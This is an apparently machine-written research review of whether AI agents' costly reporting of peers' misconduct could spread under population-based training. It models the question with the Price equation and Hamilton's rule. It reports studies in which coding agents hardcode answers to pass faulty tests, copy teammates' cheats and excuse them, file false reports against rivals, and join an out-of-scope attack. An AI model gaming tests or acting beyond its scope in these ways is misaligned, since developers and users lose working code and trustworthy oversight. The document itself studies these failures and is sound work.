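# Can costly peer-reporting among AI agents evolve under population-based training?

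## What is costly peer-reporting, and what would it mean for it to evolve?

Peer-reporting is telling an overseer about another agent's misconduct. The term comes from workplace research, where Sumanth et al. use it for employees' willingness to report their co-workers' harmful conduct to the organisation's authorities. Here the agents are AI systems that act on their own through software tools, and the overseer is any person, institution or system outside their group that can act on a report. Developers now run such agents in teams, and some training methods replace low-scoring agents with copies of high-scoring ones. Reporting a teammate can lower an agent's own score while everyone else benefits, so it is unclear whether a disposition to report could survive such training. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly by letting peer-reporting evolve while groups of agents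 compete, so the evidence has to come from related cases.

Suppose ten coding agents share a programming job. Each can make twenty tool calls, which are single actions such as reading a file or running the tests, and automated tests score the work. One agent meets a test that legitimate code cannot pass, and writes code that returns the expected answer for that one input. A second agent reads the code and recognises the trick. It can use three of its remaining calls to gather evidence and send it to the developer, or use them on its own part of the job. If it reports, the developer gets sounder code and the other eight agents avoid building on a fake result, but the reporter has three fewer calls for its own work. If the developer then copies the best-scoring agents into the next team, the reporter is slightly less likely to be copied than a silent agent, one that saw the same trick and told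 nobody.

The misconduct in this story is realistic. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) put agents in teams of 4 and 16 and gave them programming problems with one faulty test and up to 20 tool calls each. Vaid told them not to write code aimed at particular test inputs, but also that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. In the first round, before any agent could see a teammate's work, 133 of 408 broke the rule. The agents could not evolve, because Vaid copied none of them and ran them all on one released model with fixed weights.

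### Reporting, warning, sanctioning and refusing

An agent that sees a peer cheat can respond in several ways, and it is easy to cite a result about one response as if it applied to another.

A warning goes only to other agents. In one of Vaid's experiments, an honest teammate's message in the team chat, naming the faulty test and the rule, cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84. The experimenter had planted the message, and nobody outside the team received it. The live agents could stop work and explain why, but they explained the fault in the test. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about warnings but very little about peer-reporting, even though it looks almost identical to the ten-agent case.

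Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) come closer in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* They placed three live agents in a chat with a scripted fourth, which in some teams announced that it had hardcoded the expected value, and they recorded whether the live agents mentioned this in their final reports. These reports go to the user, so a mention counts as peer-reporting. But the peer-reporting was barely costly, because every agent had to write a final report anyway and only needed to add a sentence about its teammate.

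A sanction is a penalty that one agent imposes directly on another, usually at some loss to itself. For example, an agent might give up some of its own points to reduce a cheat's. Sanctions work through the power agents hold over one another, so they need no overseer, whereas a report has no effect until an outside overseer reads it, believes it and acts on it.

Refusal means declining to join in. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models Vaid tested, followed the rule in every case and pointed out the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. That is exemplary conduct on its own task, but it doesn't show what the model would do about the teammate, because an agent can refuse to cheat and still not report others who do.

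### What a report costs, and whom it helps

Reporting is costly when it lowers the reporter's own score, or its chance of being copied, relative to staying silent. Most obviously, the reporter spends compute, such as tool calls, tokens or time, on checking and writing up what happened. It may also give up reward it would have earned by using the cheat or finishing its own work. Peers may retaliate if they can identify the reporter. Human whistleblowers face ostracism and harassment, and AI teammates could withhold help or stop sharing results. Finally, the overseer may throw out the whole submission, so the reporter fails along with the rest of the team.

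Reporting is costly only if it leaves an agent worse off than staying silent, and rewards and penalties can reverse that. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes a bounty pool: an agent flags a suspicious pattern in another agent's behaviour, an overseer verifies it, and the agent that flagged it collects a payment. If the payment exceeds the loss, reporting is no longer costly, and its spread needs no special explanation. Reporting can also benefit the reporter by accident when copying depends on rank. If the overseer cancels a cheat's points, the cheat drops below the reporter in the ranking, and in a small group that could be worth more to the reporter than the three tool calls used to report. An experimenter studying costly reporting therefore has to measure the cost, since a report that looks like a sacrifice may leave the reporter better off.

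Reporting benefits teammates, who avoid bad code and have fewer cheats to imitate, and the user, who gets work that does what it should. If overseers act on reports consistently, misconduct may also become less attractive across the whole population. Vaid offers a little evidence that an overseer's action matters. When the experimenter wrote in the shared record that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheat, the share of agents copying it fell from 96% to 68%. No agent's report had prompted that entry.

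Reporting can also help or hurt the reporter's own team. Trevino and Victor (1992), in *Peer Reporting of Unethical Behavior*, expected that people's judgments of reporters, and their own inclination to report, would depend on whether the misconduct threatened the group's interests and whether reporting was part of a member's role. Their two scenario studies gave mixed support. The distinction between misconduct that hurts the group and misconduct that doesn't is sharper for AI teams. Exposing a cheat that breaks the team's product can restore the score the team lost because of it. But if the cheat raises the team's score by fooling the tests, exposing it helps the developer at the team's expense. Reporting then puts the reporter at a disadvantage to its teammates and its team at a disadvantage to other teams.

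### Variation, inheritance and differences in copying

A disposition evolves by selection when agents differ in it, copies resemble their originals in it, and having it changes how many copies an agent leaves. These conditions don't require genes, and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes how AI agents meet them: their algorithms, data and computing resources vary, developers adapt new agents from earlier versions, and more accurate or cheaper agents are more likely to replace others.

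The most direct way to pass a disposition to report from one generation to the next is to copy the weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. The weights largely determine the network's behaviour, so the copy inherits the disposition.

Prompts can also be inherited. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), the inherited material is the system prompt, the standing instruction under which a language model works. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) moves further from training by modelling 512 users who imitate the set-ups of more successful users. Each set-up has two "genes", the model and the attitude the user prompts it to adopt, and each gene has a 0.25% chance of random replacement. A habit of reporting could spread this way through a deployed population without any retraining.

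Hyperparameters, the settings that govern a training run, can pass on a disposition indirectly. A learning rate has no obvious bearing on reporting, but some runs also set how much an agent values an internal reward relative to the task score. A developer can also give each agent a learned reward function, which rates the agent's behaviour during training, and copy that function to its successor. The successor would then inherit a motive but would still have to learn the habit.

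*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes Darwinian evolution, in which inherited behaviour stays fixed and only selection changes the mix, from Lamarckian evolution, in which individuals learn and pass on what they have learned. In the paper's model, Darwinian adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out rare, and Lamarckian learning removes this dependence on initial rarity. Learning could either help or hinder the evolution of reporting. An agent rewarded for reporting can acquire the habit and pass it on, but an agent whose training reward reflects only the tool calls it loses by reporting can unlearn the habit before it is next copied, and its successors will then start out not reporting.

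A rise in reporting is also not enough to show that selection favored it. When a language model rewrites prompts to produce new variants, its rewrites may tend toward rule-following language regardless of which agents scored best. The simulated-market study controls for this kind of bias with a neutral condition, in which prompts change without selection. An experiment on the evolution of reporting would need the same control.

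### Population-based training

Population-based training means training many agents in parallel while repeatedly replacing weak ones with altered copies of strong ones. It began as a way of tuning hyperparameters. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, set it out as a loop:

1. The developer creates a population of agents, each with its own weights and hyperparameters. For game-playing agents the populations ranged from 10 to 80.
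2. The agents train in parallel, each on its own, by ordinary gradient steps.
3. The program evaluates each agent at intervals. In the games it used the rewards from the last ten episodes.
4. Once an agent has trained long enough since its last turn (one to ten million steps in the games), the program compares it with the others. Under a rule known as truncation selection, an agent in the bottom 20% takes on the weights and hyperparameters of an agent drawn at random from the top 20%.
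5. The program perturbs the copied hyperparameters, for example by multiplying each of them by 0.8 or 1.2.
6. Training continues from the copied weights, and the cycle repeats.

All the agents that descend from one set of weights form a lineage, and after enough cycles a few lineages may fill the population.

An ordinary gradient update, by contrast, changes one policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. The update is θ ← θ + α∇J(θ), where θ is the agent's weights, J its expected reward and α the step size. It does not compare agents' scores to decide which ones stay in the population. If reporting loses reward, the update tends to make that agent report less. Copying replaces the weaker agent completely with the stronger one, including all of the stronger one's dispositions. An excellent programmer that reports its peers can therefore spread its reporting along with its programming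 skill, and an excellent programmer that doesn't report can spread its tendency not to report in the same way.

The score used to choose which agents to copy can also differ from the reward used for the gradient steps, although Jaderberg and colleagues note that the two ought to correlate. In their toy problem, the true score is Q = 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²), but each of two workers can follow gradients only on a substitute, Q̂ = 1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²), with hyperparameters that at first let one worker improve only θ₀ and the other only θ₁. Working separately, both stop improving at about 0.4. When the weaker worker copies the stronger every four iterations and slightly changes its direction, they reach the optimum of 1.2, and most of the gain comes from the copying. For peer-reporting, this means that a developer could train each agent on its own task but choose which agents to copy by another measure,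 such as their whole team's results or a later audit.

Population-based training is still uncommon for language models. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) applied it to groups of eight learners on puzzles and tool-use tasks, and the groups outperformed eight independent runs with the same computing budget. Copying between learners therefore works on language models, but each learner in the study worked alone and had no peer to report.

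### Selection within and between groups

A vervet monkey that gives an alarm call is a close biological analogue of the reporter. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains, the call warns other monkeys of a predator but draws attention to the caller. A monkey that stays quiet still hears the others' calls and runs less risk. Quiet monkeys therefore do better within any one group, but a group with many callers may survive where a group with few does not. An alarm call is a warning in the sense used above, since it goes to other monkeys, but the same conflict between individual and group advantage applies to reports.

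Within-group selection spreads variants that outscore other members of their own group, while between-group selection spreads variants that are common in groups that outscore other groups. For example, a developer might train fifty coding teams of ten agents each. If the developer copies the top scorer from each team, selection acts within groups, and any points an agent loses by reporting count fully against it. If the developer copies entire teams whose code passes inspection, selection acts between groups, and teams with reporters may have an advantage. Ranking all five hundred agents on one list mixes the two kinds of selection, because an agent's score then reflects both its own effort and what its team did for it.

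The standard objection to relying on selection between groups is what the biologist Richard Dawkins called "subversion from within". A single selfish mutant in a group of altruists benefits from their help without helping in return, so it leaves more offspring, and individuals usually reproduce much faster than groups do. A developer training AI agents sets both rates and could copy whole teams as often as individual agents, which weakens the part of the objection based on speed. But a silent agent still has an advantage over the reporters on its team. Whether differences between teams can outweigh that advantage depends on how much reporting harms the reporter, how much it benefits others, and how reporters are distributed among the teams.

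### Arising, spreading and persisting

"Can reporting evolve?" covers three possible outcomes, and a population can achieve one without the others.

Reporting arises when an agent first does it, whether because of its original training, a prompt, a random change or something it learned. Copying cannot spread a disposition that no agent has. If a language model sometimes reports peers before selection begins, reporting has already arisen.

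Costly peer-reporting spreads when rare if a few reporters among many silent agents leave more copies, on average, than the silent agents do. These are poor conditions for a reporter. It meets plenty of misconduct, so it often takes the loss that comes with reporting, and most of those who benefit are silent agents competing with it to be copied. An overseer may also hesitate to act on one agent's word against that of nine others.

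Costly peer-reporting persists once common if a few silent newcomers cannot spread through a population of reporters. Persistence may be easier than spreading, because cheating that reporters reliably expose should become less frequent, and reporters then seldom lose score by reporting. Persistence may also be fragile in a way that is hard to notice. If nobody cheats for a long time, reporters and silent agents behave identically and score the same, so selection favors neither and the share of silent agents can rise by chance. A population may also resist one silent newcomer but not twenty arriving together.

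Testing each outcome requires a different starting population: no reporters, a few reporters among many silent agents, or a large majority of reporters with a few silent agents added. An experiment that starts with equal numbers of reporters and silent agents and ends with more reporters shows that reporting can grow from half the population, but not whether it could have reached half by itself.

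## Do AI agents report one another, and does it curb misconduct?

Whether reporting could evolve depends on how much agents differ in their tendency to report, how much reporting harms the reporter and how much it helps the group. Researchers have measured parts of this in released language models, but they didn't copy agents according to their scores. They found large differences in reporting and some benefit from speaking up, but learned very little about the harm to the reporter.

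### How much agents differ

The clearest figures come from an experiment by Ozer and colleagues, who put a scripted teammate on teams of live agents. They preregistered their hypotheses and ran 420 teams in November 2026, 60 for each of seven models. The three live agents in a team ran on the same model, and each had its own short programming task with five tests, the last of which contradicted the written specification. One task asked for a function that recognises leap years, and the faulty test wrongly treated 1900 as a leap year. The instructions said that the task counted only if every test passed, and that three earlier attempts had failed. Once all three agents had run their tests, the scripted teammate either announced that it had hardcoded its own answer, said that it had left the bad test failing and explained why in its report, or posted nothing. The experimenters assigned these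 conditions at random and told half of the teams that a human auditor reviewed the team chat.

In 140 of the teams, the scripted teammate admitted to cheating. In those teams, 31.0% of the live agents told to expect an auditor mentioned the cheating in their final report to the user, compared with 29.0% of the other live agents. Ozer and colleagues had predicted that the auditor would increase reporting. The result did not support that prediction, but it doesn't rule out an increase. The odds ratio was 1.34 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 3.42), so the true effect could be anything from a marked drop in the odds of reporting to a tripling. Also, the auditor read the chat, whereas the reports went to the user, and nothing in the instructions suggested that anyone would act on a report.

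The choice of model mattered far more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the teammate in 90.0% of cases without an auditor and 96.7% with one, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 86.7% of cases either way. The other five models did so in 0% to 20.0% of cases. These rates mean that the two Claude models produced about 108 of the 126 reports, although they accounted for only 120 of the 420 agents.

Some of this gap exists because the models didn't always see the misconduct. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol submitted its work as soon as its tests passed and never opened the chat, so it knew of no misconduct to report. The other four models read the scripted teammate's messages in 85% to 98% of cases and still rarely told the user, so ignorance explains much less of their failure to report.

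A more serious complication is that the models that reported were also the ones that behaved well. No Claude agent cheated on its own task, while most agents from the other five models did. An agent that has just hardcoded an answer would draw attention to its own cheating by exposing a teammate's. Some agents that cheated did mention the teammate, but as an excuse. One, running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, told the user that it was following "the team's established practice". The coding rule counted any final report that told the user that the teammate had hardcoded an answer, so a few of the low figures may include such excuses. The experiment therefore can't separate a disposition to report from a general disposition towards honesty. If the two go together, a training score that rewards hardcoding could eliminate reporters even when reporting itself doesn't lower their score.

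*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, also found that the frequency of whistleblowing varies widely between model families. The researchers placed agents in a varied set of staged but realistic misconduct scenarios and tested whether they would use their tools to disclose suspected misconduct to outside parties, such as regulators, without the user's instruction or knowledge. Because a model may behave better when it recognises a test, the researchers checked both the models' outputs and their internal activations, and found less awareness of being tested than in comparable earlier work. A regulator counts as an overseer, but the evaluation covers how an agent responds to misconduct in its assigned work, not whether it will expose a fellow agent on which it depends.

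Staged tests may also overstate how often agents report in real incidents. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although they recognised it as out of scope, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). As of late August, Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the attack (*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*).

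### Could copying pass these differences on?

The gap between Claude and the other models shows that current methods can produce both agents that report often and agents that almost never do. But the seven models differ in training data, size, skill and other respects, any of which could produce the gap, so it doesn't show that reporting is heritable under training. Population-based training usually works on variants of one model, so the relevant question is how much those variants differ in reporting.

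In a population of ten copies of Claude Opus 5.5, the figures above suggest that about nine would report the cheating teammate and one might not. All ten have the same weights, so the silent one would be silent because of its task or the randomness in how a language model chooses words. If a developer copied the silent agent ten times, the copies would report about as often as the original ten. Selection can change the reporting rate only once training gives the copies different weights, hyperparameters or prompts that affect reporting.

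Prompts are the best-supported cause of differences in how often agents report, because researchers have changed the prompt while keeping the model fixed. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, a system prompt that nudged the agent to act morally substantially increased whistleblowing. If developers copy the prompts of successful agents, a line like that could spread or disappear depending on how well the agents that have it perform.

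Prompt wording can affect how often agents report problems even when it doesn't mention morality. Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, gave agents repository repairs that they could not complete without editing a protected test. Under a strict prompt that put the test off limits, Claude Fable 5.1 escalated the problem to a human in all 25 episodes. Under a prompt that told agents to stop if they found a flawed test, it escalated in only 6 of 28. It never edited the protected test under either prompt. One sentence in a prompt may therefore be enough to make an agent stop without informing a human, although the samples are small, the strict runs came from an archived baseline, and an agent that escalates its own impossible task is not exposing a peer.

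To test decisively whether agents inherit differences in reporting through their weights, researchers would copy agents that report more than others in the same population, train the copies further, and check whether they still report more. None of these experiments did that. Further training can change how often agents report. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), reporting to humans declined in two of three scenarios while agents trained on a collective reward.

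### Do warnings reduce cheating?

Most of the evidence that speaking up helps concerns warnings. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models, all on programming problems with a faulty test. The largest tracked cheating in 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and another 64 always submitted honest code. In some networks the honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, and in others they said nothing.

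After three rounds, 12% of the live agents were cheating in the networks with warnings, compared with 30% in the networks where the planted honest agents stayed silent. The planted agents submitted honest code in both cases, so the difference comes from the warnings rather than their example. However, they made up a quarter of each network, so the result shows what effect warnings can have once they are common. It doesn't show how much a lone agent could reduce cheating by speaking up among hundreds of silent ones.

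A smaller experiment shows more clearly what each extra warning adds. When the shared record showed one cheat among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents went on to cheat. After one warning in the chat, 12 of 80 did, and after two warnings, 2 of 80. The first warning prevented 49 cases of cheating and the second only 10 more, because few were left to prevent. If giving a warning reduced an agent's reward, the second agent to warn would lose as much as the first but prevent only about a fifth as many cases.

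Warnings worked much less well once the system had approved a cheat. In a separate comparison, 82% of agents cheated after a warning when the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% after the same warning when the cheat had no label. The warning still reduced cheating in the accepted case. A warning also worked less well when an honest agent put it in the record as a note above its own code, instead of in the chat. With the note, 78 of 84 agents copied an accepted cheat, compared with 81 of 84 without it.

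An overseer could in principle withdraw the approval, which a warning can't do. But in another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. They had learned a method that passed the tests and could still use it despite the rejection. A report may therefore do more good if the overseer also removes the cheat from the shared record, although Vaid did not test this.

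All the warnings came from planted agents, so they show how a warning affects its readers but not whether live agents would send one, let alone report a cheat to an overseer. The reports that Vaid recorded from Claude Opus 5.5 were also about the faulty test, not the teammate. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, live agents rarely confronted the cheat directly. Only two, both running on Claude Opus 5.5, answered it in the chat and urged it to tell its user. Agents that disapproved mostly said so in the final report, which the teammate would never see.

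### Does less cheating mean a higher group score?

Less cheating is good for the developer, but selection between groups acts on scores, and in Vaid's problems only cheating submissions pass every visible test. So when a warning persuades an agent to be honest, fewer submissions pass. If a developer had ranked the networks by visible tests and copied the best, the silent networks, with 30% cheating, would probably have beaten the ones with warnings. Ranking them by hidden tests with correct answers could well have reversed the order.

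A willingness to warn also doesn't affect the score when nobody cheats. All 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem.

### What happens when an overseer acts on reports?

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studied peer-reporting in simulations where reports had consequences. The three settings were marketing agents competing for votes on social media, chatbots competing for users, and fishing fleets sharing a lake. Agents received written rules and could report violators to the platform. Half of each population were well-behaved agents and half were bad ones, which the researchers had either fine-tuned on unrelated harmful material, such as bad advice and insecure code, or prompted to win aggressively. At first the platform removed every agent that anyone reported, and removed agents earned nothing from then on.

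With the fine-tuned bad agents, this rule removed well-behaved agents nearly as fast as bad ones in the social-media and chatbot settings. Without being trained or told to, the bad agents had started filing false reports against their competitors. In the fishing setting, their reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that the reporters' incentives explain the difference, since an agent competing for votes benefits from removing any rival, while removing a fleet that overfishes protects the stock all the fleets depend on.

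Reporting worked better when a small language model checked each report before the platform acted. The researchers scored each rule by how well it removed violators while sparing compliant agents, with 1 meaning no better than chance. Checking improved the score in all 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. Against the fine-tuned agents, it raised the score from 1.33 to 1.89 in the social-media setting, from 1.10 to 1.89 in the chatbot setting and from 3.14 to 3.76 in the fishing setting.

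Peer-reports can therefore help an overseer find wrongdoers, as long as the overseer can tell true reports from false ones. It is less clear whether they also deter misconduct, because the scores measure removals and not how the remaining agents behaved. Ye and Steinhardt's agents were also rivals, so removing one left more for the others, whereas a team like the ten coding agents may finish less of its work if it loses a member.

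### What reporting costs

In the study by Ozer and colleagues, an agent could report its teammate by adding little more than a sentence to its final report. No reward depended on what that report said about the teammate, and the scripted teammate could not retaliate. Agents could take up to 20 turns but used a median of 8, so a typical agent could have made even a separate call to a reporting tool without giving up any work. The Claude models reported at rates of 87% to 97% when reporting required almost no sacrifice, and the same agents might report less if each report used up turns that they needed.

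*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* offers a hint that reporting competes with ordinary work for an agent's effort. Agents blew the whistle less when their assigned task was more complex, and when they were given more tools and a detailed workflow, which offered obvious things to do other than report. But agents may also fail to notice evidence of misconduct during a complex task, and they may take a detailed workflow as a sign of what the user wants done. Neither result measures how much reporting would lower an agent's score.

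In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, a report could even benefit the agent that made it, by removing a rival. If a developer copied the highest-scoring agents in such a setting, reporting might well spread, but the agents would accuse rivals whether or not they had done anything wrong. An experimenter who only counted reports could mistake this for the evolution of honest peer-reporting.

Ye and Steinhardt also tried a rule under which the platform removed the reporter instead of the accused if the checking model rejected the report. The rule discouraged floods of false reports, but it punished honest mistakes as harshly as malicious accusations. In the chatbot setting with fine-tuned bad agents, it scored 0.72, worse than chance. A reporter could lose all its future reward under this rule, but only if the checker rejected its report. This differs from a setting where every report, true or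 false, reduces the reporter's reward.

These experiments don't measure the ordinary cost to a truthful reporter, and that cost may vary. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (2026) notes that whether a report on another agent's task costs the reporter depends on how the agents share rewards. An experimenter could measure the cost directly by giving agents a tight budget of tool calls, letting only some of them report, and comparing the two groups' scores on the same tasks with the same misconduct in view.

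## When can group success outweigh the cost to the reporter?

Reporters can become more common in the whole population even if they leave fewer copies than their silent teammates, as long as teams with many reporters leave enough extra copies. In the early 1970s George Price devised an equation that separates these two effects exactly. He intended it for selection of any kind, not only for genes, so it applies unchanged to copied AI agents. The experiments on released models didn't measure the quantities in the equation, so a worked example has to use invented numbers.

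### Splitting the change in two

Suppose a developer divides a population of agents into teams of equal size. Let p_i be the share of reporters in team i and p their share in the whole population. An agent's fitness is the number of copies it leaves, w_i is the average fitness in team i, and w̄ is the average in the population. After one round of copying, team i's descendants make up w_i/w̄ times as large a part of the population as the team did before. If a share p_i′ of those descendants are reporters, the change in the population is

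Δp = E[(w_i/w̄)p_i′] − E[p_i],

where E means the average over teams. Adding and subtracting E[(w_i/w̄)p_i] splits the change into two parts:

Δp = E[(w_i/w̄ − 1)p_i] + E[(w_i/w̄)(p_i′ − p_i)].

The first part equals the covariance between a team's fitness and its share of reporters, divided by w̄. This covariance is positive when teams with more reporters than average also leave more copies than average. Writing Δp_i for p_i′ − p_i and multiplying everything by w̄ gives the Price equation for a population of groups:

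w̄Δp = Cov(w_i, p_i) + E(w_iΔp_i).

In *The Price equation program* (2018), the covariance term is the change caused by selection between groups, and the second term is the change caused by selection within groups. The second term can be read this way only if copies keep their originals' disposition. Frank (2012) points out in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* that this term includes all change not caused by selection between the units in the covariance term, so if agents unlearn reporting during training, that loss is part of it too.

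### The rule for reporters

Suppose that reporting has a fitness cost c for the reporter and produces a total benefit B, shared equally among the n team members, so that each member, including the reporter, receives B/n. If a fraction p_i of the agents in a team report, every member gains Bp_i. With base fitness w₀, a silent agent has fitness w₀ + Bp_i, a reporter has w₀ + Bp_i − c, and the team average is w₀ + (B − c)p_i.

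Between teams, the covariance is (B − c) times the variance of p_i. Within team i, reporters have a fitness c lower than their silent teammates, which contributes −cp_i(1 − p_i). To combine the two terms, count each reporter as 1 and each silent agent as 0. The total variance of the trait is then p(1 − p). Relatedness, r, is the fraction of this variance that lies between teams, so the variance of p_i is rp(1 − p) and the average of p_i(1 − p_i) is (1 − r)p(1 − p). Substituting both gives

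w̄Δp = p(1 − p)[r(B − c) − (1 − r)c],

which simplifies to

Δp = p(1 − p)(rB − c)/w̄.

Reporting spreads when rB exceeds c, a version of Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton developed to explain altruism between relatives. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) gives the standard biological definition of altruism as behaviour that reduces the actor's fitness and increases another individual's. Costly reporting that helps teammates fits this definition.

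The benefit B has to show up in the score the developer uses to choose which agents to copy. If a cheat raises the team's score by fooling the tests, exposing it lowers that score, so B is negative and rB can't exceed c at any level of relatedness. A higher r would speed up the loss of reporters, because whole teams of them would fall behind. The rule also assumes that B stays the same however many teammates report, but in Vaid's experiment a second warning prevented far fewer cheats than the first.

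### A worked example

Suppose one team of ten has eight reporters and another team of ten has two. Base fitness is 10. Each reporter adds 0.5 to the fitness of every member of its team, including itself, and loses 1, so B is 5 and c is 1. Reporting therefore leaves an agent 0.5 worse off than staying silent.

| | Team with 8 reporters | Team with 2 reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to each member | 4 | 1 |
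| Fitness of each reporter | 13 | 10 |
| Fitness of each silent agent | 14 | 11 |
| Copies left by all reporters | 104 | 20 |
| Copies left by the whole team | 132 | 108 |
| Reporters' share before copying | 80% | 20% |
| Reporters' share after copying | 78.8% | 18.5% |

The share of reporters falls within both teams. Across the population, however, it rises from 50% to 51.7% (124 of 240 copies), because the team with more reporters contributes 55% of the next generation instead of half.

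The rule gives the same answer. The teams' shares of reporters, 0.8 and 0.2, each differ from the average by 0.3, so the variance between teams is 0.09. The total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so r is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. This makes rB 1.8, more than the cost of 1, and the share of reporters rises by 0.25 × 0.8/12, or about 1.7 percentage points. Selection between teams adds 3 points, and selection within teams removes about 1.3.

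If each team has five reporters, r is 0. Every reporter has fitness 11.5 and every silent agent 12.5, so the reporters' share falls to 47.9%. The same number of reporters produces the same total benefit, but neither team has an advantage.

The result also depends on letting the better team leave more copies. If the developer gave both original teams the same number of successors, the reporters' share would fall to 48.7%, the average of 78.8% and 18.5%. Copying the best few agents from each team gives the teams equal numbers of successors in this way.

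### Why one round is not enough

The Price equation describes one round of copying. Frank explains that applying it to the next round requires that round's own fitnesses and a new record of which descendants came from which ancestors. For reporters, the most important missing fact is how the developer forms the next teams.

Suppose the developer has many such pairs of teams, pools all the copies after the first round and assigns them at random to new teams of ten. Some teams still get more reporters than others by chance, but r is only about 1/n, or 0.1 here, so rB is 0.5, less than the cost. On average, the reporters' share falls from 51.7% to 50.6% in the next round and 49.6% in the round after, so two rounds of shuffling more than cancel the first round's gain.

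Under random grouping, rB equals B/n, the reporter's own share of the benefit. Reporting therefore spreads only if the reporter gains more from its own report than it loses, and in that case the report isn't costly. Teammates' gains don't affect whether reporting spreads, because they go to reporters and silent agents in proportion to each type's share of the population.

Keeping the teams apart isn't enough either. If the two original teams never mix, and each grows in proportion to its total fitness while B stays at 5, the reporters' share rises for eight rounds to about 59% and then begins to fall. By then the team that started with more reporters makes up most of the population, so little variation remains between teams. Once r drops below c/B, which is 0.2 here, reporters lose more within teams than they gain between them. To prevent this, a developer would need to keep producing teams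 that differ in their share of reporters.

### What keeps relatedness high

Small founding groups produce such differences by chance. If a developer builds each team by copying k randomly chosen agents equally often, r is about 1/k. A team with one founder is uniform, so r is 1. In the example, reporting spreads with up to four founders per team. *Multilevel selection favors fragmentation modes that maintain cooperative interactions in multispecies communities* finds a similar effect in simulations of microbes. When groups start small, some contain no cheats, whereas infinitely large groups would all contain a few, which would grow faster than the other microbes.

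How teams are founded matters most when reporters are rare. If one reporter arises among fifty teams of ten, r is just under 0.1, and the reporter is likely to disappear for the same reason as under random grouping. If the developer puts ten reporters together in one team and leaves the other forty-nine teams silent, r is 1, and the reporters' share rises from 2% to about 2.8% in one round. A developer who wants reporting to spread from a small start could begin with one full team of reporters instead of scattering them across teams.

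Migration between teams reduces r again. Suppose every team has ten agents and is uniform, and the developer replaces half of each team with agents drawn at random from the population. This lowers r from 1 to 0.3, and a second exchange lowers it to about 0.14, ignoring any change from selection in between. In the example, reporting would still spread after one exchange but not after two. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists small groups, high relatedness, rare migration and the extinction of entire groups, with no survivors joining new groups, among the conditions that make group selection most effective. Most biologists think these conditions are too rare in nature for group selection to explain much cooperation, but a developer can impose all of them by choosing how to build, copy and delete teams.

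Copying whole teams also removes competition within them. If every member of a team leaves the same number of copies, the reporter and its silent teammates share the cost equally, and reporting spreads whenever B exceeds c and teams differ at all. In the worked example, copying each whole team in proportion to its total score would raise the reporters' share to 53% instead of 51.7%. Even if the developer assembled the teams at random, the share would rise from 50% to about 50.8%. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* describes the members of such groups as having a shared fate. A collective reward can have a similar effect on training by spreading the reporter's loss across its team.

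An experiment on flour beetles supports the claim that selecting whole groups can work even when their members are grouped at random. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* recounts how the biologist Michael Wade selected randomly formed groups for larger or smaller populations. Population size changed in both directions under group selection, but selecting individual beetles had no effect. The experiment does not show whether altruism would have spread, because it selected for population size rather than for an act that is costly to the individual beetle.

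The timing of selection and the choice of competitors also affect the result. Frank (2011) explains in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* that more rounds of selection within groups for each round between them favour traits that win within groups. If a developer replaced individual agents every hour but whole teams every month, silent agents would have hundreds of chances to spread inside a team before the team's own score counted. *The cancellation effect at the group level* finds that cooperative groups have a smaller advantage when groups compete only with nearby ones. A team of reporters ranked only against teams from its own lineage would likewise have a smaller advantage, because most of its rivals would also be reporters.

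For the longer run, *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection* calculates how strong competition between groups must be for cooperation to survive. It treats groups and populations as so large that chance plays no part. In one version of the model, the minimum strength is

λ* = θπ(1)/(G(1) − G(0)).

Here π(1) is the advantage of a defector in a group made up almost entirely of cooperators, and G(1) − G(0) is the advantage of a fully cooperative group over a fully uncooperative one. The value of θ is higher when few groups start near full cooperation. For reporting, the formula implies that what a silent agent saves in a team of reporters matters more than what it saves in an average team. If a team of reporters has little misconduct left to report, the saving may be small, and fairly weak selection between teams could preserve reporting.

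### A model with splitting groups

*Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2006) models a population divided into groups. Individuals play a game with other members of their group, and those that score better reproduce faster. Offspring stay in the group, and a group that reaches its maximum size can split in two. When one splits, another disappears, so the number of groups stays constant. Groups with many cooperators grow faster and therefore split more often, without anyone choosing which groups to copy.

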